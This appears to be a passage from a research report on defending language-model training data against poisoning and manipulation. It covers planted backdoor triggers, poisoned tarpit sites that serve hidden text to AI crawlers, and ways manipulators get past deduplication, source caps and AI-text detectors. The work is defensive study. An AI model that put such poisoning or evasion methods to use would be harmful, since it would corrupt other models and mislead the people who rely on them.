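Removing near-copies works against people who post the same text many times. The blogger's tarpit reused a small pool of pages under many addresses, so the 179 pages that Common Crawl stored from it contained only 55 different documents. Removing near-copies did almost nothing against tools that write new text for each address or visit, because only 16 of the 525 stored pages from Poison Fountain and another tarpit, Nepenthes, were repeats. Graf and colleagues found that removing duplicate documents did not change how many of their planted comments survived.

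Developers already remove duplicates, so using this to counter manipulation takes little extra work. But it is becoming less effective because a seller with a chatbot can word every copy differently. It can also miss a scripted passage that many newspapers print inside otherwise different articles.

Rewriting web pages with a language model before training changes all of their wording. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia, the paraphrasing removed nearly all the crudest poison but kept about two thirds of the planted claims about companies. In poison meant to make a model give harmful answers, the answers survived in 70% of documents, but the trigger phrase rarely did. Rewriting can therefore break a backdoor and still leave harmful text in the training set.

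On résumés, rewriting would probably remove the secret dash that a group of freelancers had agreed on but keep a false claim to know SQL, so people can still get a claim through by stating it in plain prose. The developer also has to pay to run a language model over the whole collection, and the resulting AI-written text has problems of its own. Graf and colleagues measured what survived the rewriting but did not train a model on the rewritten text.

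### Limits on any one source

A developer can cap the number of pages it takes from each website. Zhang and colleagues found 564 different tarpit documents from three sites in Common Crawl, and another 4,353 on two sites run by the developer of a third tool, Iocaine. A limit of 100 pages per site would have removed at least 92% of these 4,917 documents, leaving at most 369. It would also have cut the Pravda network's English site from about 40,000 pages to 100.

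Most honest small sites would lose nothing. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. Among the less-linked sites that make up 99% of the web's domains, the median site had between 9 and 28 pages. The losses would fall on large sites, including encyclopedias and platforms where thousands of unconnected people write. A developer could exempt those, but would then have to decide which large sites deserve an exemption.

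A publisher can get around the cap by buying more domains. The cap also doesn't limit comments spread over thousands of other people's sites, or job applicants, who submit one file each. These figures are calculated from stored pages, and nobody in these studies compared models trained with and without a cap.

### Comments, older copies and hidden text

Graf and colleagues propose treating comments differently from the rest of a page. The extraction software could delete them or save them separately for stricter filtering. WordPress appears on 85% of pages with comments, so software that recognised its layout would cover most cases. But on a question-and-answer forum the comments are the useful part, and under a news article they may correct a mistake. Someone whose comments no longer get through could post whole articles on a free blog instead.

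Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of the same page from different crawls. If an article from 2019 suddenly gains four comments praising the same brand, a developer could hold back the new text. This requires storing and matching several copies of each page, and pages often change for legitimate reasons. New pages have no earlier copy to compare, so an author could avoid the check by publishing on them. Graf and colleagues did not test either idea.

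Hidden text is easier to find, because a person looking at the page can't see it. In the hireEZ study of résumés, about six in seven of the main detector's flags were correct. A firm can run such a detector on every file as it arrives, but reading each page as an image costs far more, which would be a serious obstacle on the web.

A website using Poison Fountain can also get around this check by recognising AI crawlers and sending them the poisoned text, while human visitors get the normal page. The crawler's saved copy then looks consistent and contains no hidden text. To detect the substitution, a developer would have to visit the page again as an ordinary browser and compare the two versions. For résumés, the simplest way around the check is to state the false claim in visible text.

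### Recording who wrote a text and why

A provenance record doesn't depend on how the text reads. It is easy to keep on the direct route, because when our applicant submits her résumé, the vendor already knows the date, which version of the screener was running and whether she saw her match score first. If the vendor stores these facts, it can compare résumés written before and after a change to the screener, or check whether people who saw a score of 2.5 added skills they couldn't demonstrate at interview.

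A web crawler records a page's address and date but rarely anything about the author's motive, so developers have to guess it from the site. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. This would also penalise bloggers who leave their comments open and moderate them well.

Public discussion can supply some of the missing information. Reddit users had named all three sites where Zhang and colleagues first found tarpit or poison pages, so a developer who read those threads could have blocked the sites without analysing their text. But none of the posts named the two Iocaine sites, which held 88.5% of all the stored pages. A blocklist also misses copies on other sites, so it would have missed most of the state-scripted text in CulturaX.

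Authors can disguise where their text comes from, for instance by paying a respectable site to publish it. Provenance records are still worth keeping, because without them a developer can't limit how much text comes from one source, compare dates or keep older text separate.

### A reserve of older text

Text that people wrote before a model existed can't be an attempt to please that model. A developer can set such text aside to train on or to compare with newer text.

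The obvious way to avoid AI-written text is to train on web pages from before 2022. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of pages containing text that AI wrote or edited rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026, growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. There is also some evidence that training on older human text works well. Ziv and colleagues trained a hotel recommender on human reviews, and it performed just as well when it was later given generated ones.

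Old text contains manipulation too. Website owners were writing for search engines long before ChatGPT, and applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019. The cut-off has to be the date when people learned about the particular judge, which may differ by employer or platform.

A reserve also goes out of date. It contains no new slang, products or job skills, and the Freelancer.com records show how an old link between text and quality can disappear. The reserve is therefore more useful as a comparison than as the only training data. If mentioning a certificate on a résumé used to predict good work and no longer does, the firm knows something has changed, but it needs fresh labels to find out what.

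The developer should date each page by when it was crawled, because authors can put a false date on a new page. It should also store the text, which authors can't then rewrite. If it stores only the link, someone could buy the domain after it expires and replace what was there.

### Tracing behaviour back to its source

If a finished model behaves oddly, its developer may want to know which training examples caused the behavior. *Influence functions*, the best-known method for finding them, estimate how the model's output would change if it had been trained without a particular example. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model to get this estimate.

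This could find manipulation that every filter missed, but the estimates are hard to trust. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that an example may score highly because it shares some other feature with the question. Suppose a screener has started to favour the phrase "team player". The highest-scoring examples might all be sales résumés, because sales applicants use the phrase often, even if their résumés did not cause the change. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the examples.

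Researchers usually test these methods by planting a small set of bad examples and checking whether the method finds them. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) does this with harmful answers, backdoors and false knowledge, because nobody knows which examples in a real training set caused a given behavior. Planted examples are easier to find than an influence spread across many documents. If training on tailored letters from 10,000 applicants led a model to favor such letters, each letter contributed almost nothing, so there is no small set of responsible examples to find.

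A more reliable test is to remove a whole suspicious group of texts, retrain, and compare the new model with the original. A firm with a small screening model can afford this, but the developer of a large language model can usually afford it only on a smaller version, which may not behave the same way.

### Why AI-written text is a separate problem

A filter for AI-written text is a poor filter for manipulated text, and vice versa, because the two only partly overlap. Our applicant might use a chatbot to describe her real experience with SQL, and someone else might lie in his own words.

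The usual worry about AI-written text is *model collapse*, in which models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose the variety of the original data. The danger depends heavily on whether the AI-written text replaces the human text or adds to it.

A very simple model shows why. Suppose it records only the average and variance (a measure of spread) of ten real numbers, then generates ten new ones from a bell curve with that average and variance. If the next model learns only from the new numbers, it loses a tenth of the variance on average, because a small sample tends to miss the extremes. The losses multiply if every later model also learns only from the one before. Now suppose each model learns instead from the ten real numbers and everything generated since.

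| Model | Variance left if new data replace old | Variance left if new data are added |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 90% | 90% |
| 10th | 35% | 85% |
| 50th | 0.5% | 85% |
| Limit | 0% | 84% |

By the fiftieth model, only one number in fifty is real in the second case, but most of the variety is still there.

Recent papers agree that replacing real data with generated data is harmful, but disagree about how safe it is to add generated data to real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, for data that follow a bell curve, collapse is inevitable when generated data replace real data in every generation, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes this result. *Position* (2026), a paper on communities whose languages have little text online, says that the most dramatic failures in the literature often come from experiments that replace all the real data, a setup it calls unrealistic.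 But it also cites work in which making about 1% of the data generated text changes how much a model gains from more data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% generated data can stop further progress.

These findings are compatible, since keeping human data can stop a model from getting steadily worse while generated data may still limit how much it improves. The theoretical results come from simplified models, and language models have kept improving as the share of AI-written pages has risen, so the 0.1% figure is a poor guide to what will happen in practice.

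AI text on the web is closer to adding to human text than to replacing it, since about three quarters of pages still contain no detectable AI text. But developers can also lose access to human text. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that more than 28% of the best-maintained and most important sources in C4 fully restricted AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024. If a developer respects those restrictions in each new crawl and keeps no older copy, its training data moves some way towards replacing human text with AI text.

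The collapse models leave out the effect of people choosing which AI text to submit. For example, an applicant might generate five letters and send the one with the best match score.

### Detecting AI-written text

The best commercial detectors now make few mistakes on clear cases. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly labelled all 200 human texts and all 200 AI-written ones. A sample of 200 can't rule out an error rate of about 1.5%, but in a much larger sample from Visokay and colleagues, the newest version of Pangram they used flagged only 2 of 20,100 control pages from before AI text was common. It caught only about 71% of the AI-written texts in a non-English test.

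If 240 of every 1,000 pages in a collection were AI-written, filtering with a detector that misses 29% of them would remove 170 and leave 70, so about 8% of the remaining pages would still be AI-written.

Free detectors vary enormously. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 of them on academic papers by non-native English speakers, before and after a professional edited the English. The papers in the table date from 2018 to 2022, before chatbots were widely used, so every flag is almost certainly wrong.

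| Detector | Original papers flagged | Edited papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same human edits made one detector more likely to flag text as AI-written and another less likely, which suggests that detectors respond to style as well as to who wrote the text. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the papers. The study also included no papers by native speakers, so it can't show how the errors compare with those for native speakers. Binoculars had the fewest false alarms in this study, but Visokay and colleagues found that it caught only 15% of AI-written text in languages other than English.

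Filtering training data with an AI detector would remove the work of many honest writers who use AI lightly, and keep most of the AI text that people had disguised. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on published abstracts after light AI editing. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%. The paper warns that this adds to the risk for English learners who use AI to translate. When the researchers ran AI rewrites through software that makes text look human, more than 96% of the rewrites the detectors had previously caught got past both.

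The rate of false alarms also depends on the detector's settings. Both companies also have a "mixed" label for text that is partly AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that the two detectors rarely labeled a human essay "AI". Counting "mixed" labels as well, and accepting low-confidence labels, raised GPTZero's false alarms about tenfold. A developer who wants as little AI text as possible in the training data would be tempted to use those settings.

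Other groups may be at risk, though there is less evidence. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports anecdotes of people and detectors mistaking autistic people's writing for AI. *Position* warns that automatic filters may remove rare dialects and reclaimed words while keeping mainstream AI prose. Filters would also remove more text from small businesses and personal sites, since Visokay and colleagues estimate that 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites contain AI text, compared with 11.6% on the most-linked.

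In hiring, a filter for AI-written text could remove applications that AI had made more informative, such as those from experts who needed help with their English. It would be safer to keep all the applications, store the detector's score in the provenance record, and check whether the AI-written ones predict different outcomes.

### What developers disclose

Open projects disclose the most about their curation. The FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma 3 teams publish their data sources and tools, so outsiders could rerun the filters on poisoned text. TildeOpen's developers went further by naming the propaganda network they had blocked and explaining why they filtered some Russian text. According to Graf and colleagues, current pipelines mostly judge whole documents and don't separate comments from the main text.

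Commercial companies' filtering is harder to check. Zhang and colleagues note that commercial crawlers, including those run by AI companies, don't publish what they fetch or store. The researchers therefore had to use Common Crawl as a substitute and could not test any company's private filters, which may be much better than the open ones or about the same.

Publishing the filters also helps attackers, who can test their text on them in advance. So far this advantage looks small, at least for short comments, because rewording them with feedback from the filters did not make them significantly more likely to get through. Public access also helped outsiders, who could not otherwise have found the weaknesses described in this section.

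### What European law will require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops and data poisoning in "high-risk" systems, a category that includes tools for filtering job applications and scoring credit but not ordinary review filters, content moderation or web search. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, systems that keep learning after they go on sale must be built to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Providers must also take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

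The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

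The law clearly fits a screener that learns from its own decisions. The aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system whose biased output becomes its training data and makes the bias worse. The law's wording fits less well when applicants rewrite their résumés, because the system's output then changes the input only through people's choices. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as a cause of changing data in general, which would support a broader reading. It is also unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if its vendor trains a new version once a year.

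The poisoning rule is similarly limited. It concerns "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, which fits someone planting a backdoor much better than ten thousand applicants following the same advice.

Article 15 doesn't name any of the practices in this section. Technical standards should fill in the details, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline reports that only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026 and that the others were still in development.

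Article 50(2) of the Act could help with provenance sooner. Since 2 December 2026, it has required even older text generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form. A developer could use these marks to identify some AI-written text without guessing from its style, though paraphrasing or retyping may remove them. The marks also don't show whether the text is true.

### The practices ranked by evidence

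The ranking reflects how strong the evidence is that each practice finds or removes manipulated text. A highly ranked practice may still miss most manipulation, and none of these studies tested whether any of the practices made a later model's decisions about people more accurate. The ranking leaves out AI-text detection because it checks whether AI wrote a text, not whether someone manipulated it.

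| Rank | Practice | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comparing visible with extracted text | Hand-checked detection in real résumés, for hidden text only |
| 2 | Rewriting | Controlled tests, with nearly all crude poison removed but most planted claims kept |
| 3 | Removing duplicates | Real stored pages, where it removed copies but not newly generated text |
| 4 | Quality filters | Many tests, which mostly show them missing fluent poison |
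| 5 | Tracing behaviour to examples | Tests with planted poison, and weak agreement with actual removal |
| 6 | Keeping a reserve of older text | Indirect support from AI-text estimates and the hotel recommender |
| 7 | Recording provenance and incentive | Public posts that identified some poisoned sites and missed others |
| 8 | Limiting each source | Arithmetic on stored pages |
| 9 | Separating comments and comparing crawls | Proposals without tests |

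I expect provenance would rank much higher than seventh if anyone tested it for a firm that trains on its own applicants' files, because the firm already has that information and applicants can't easily fake it.
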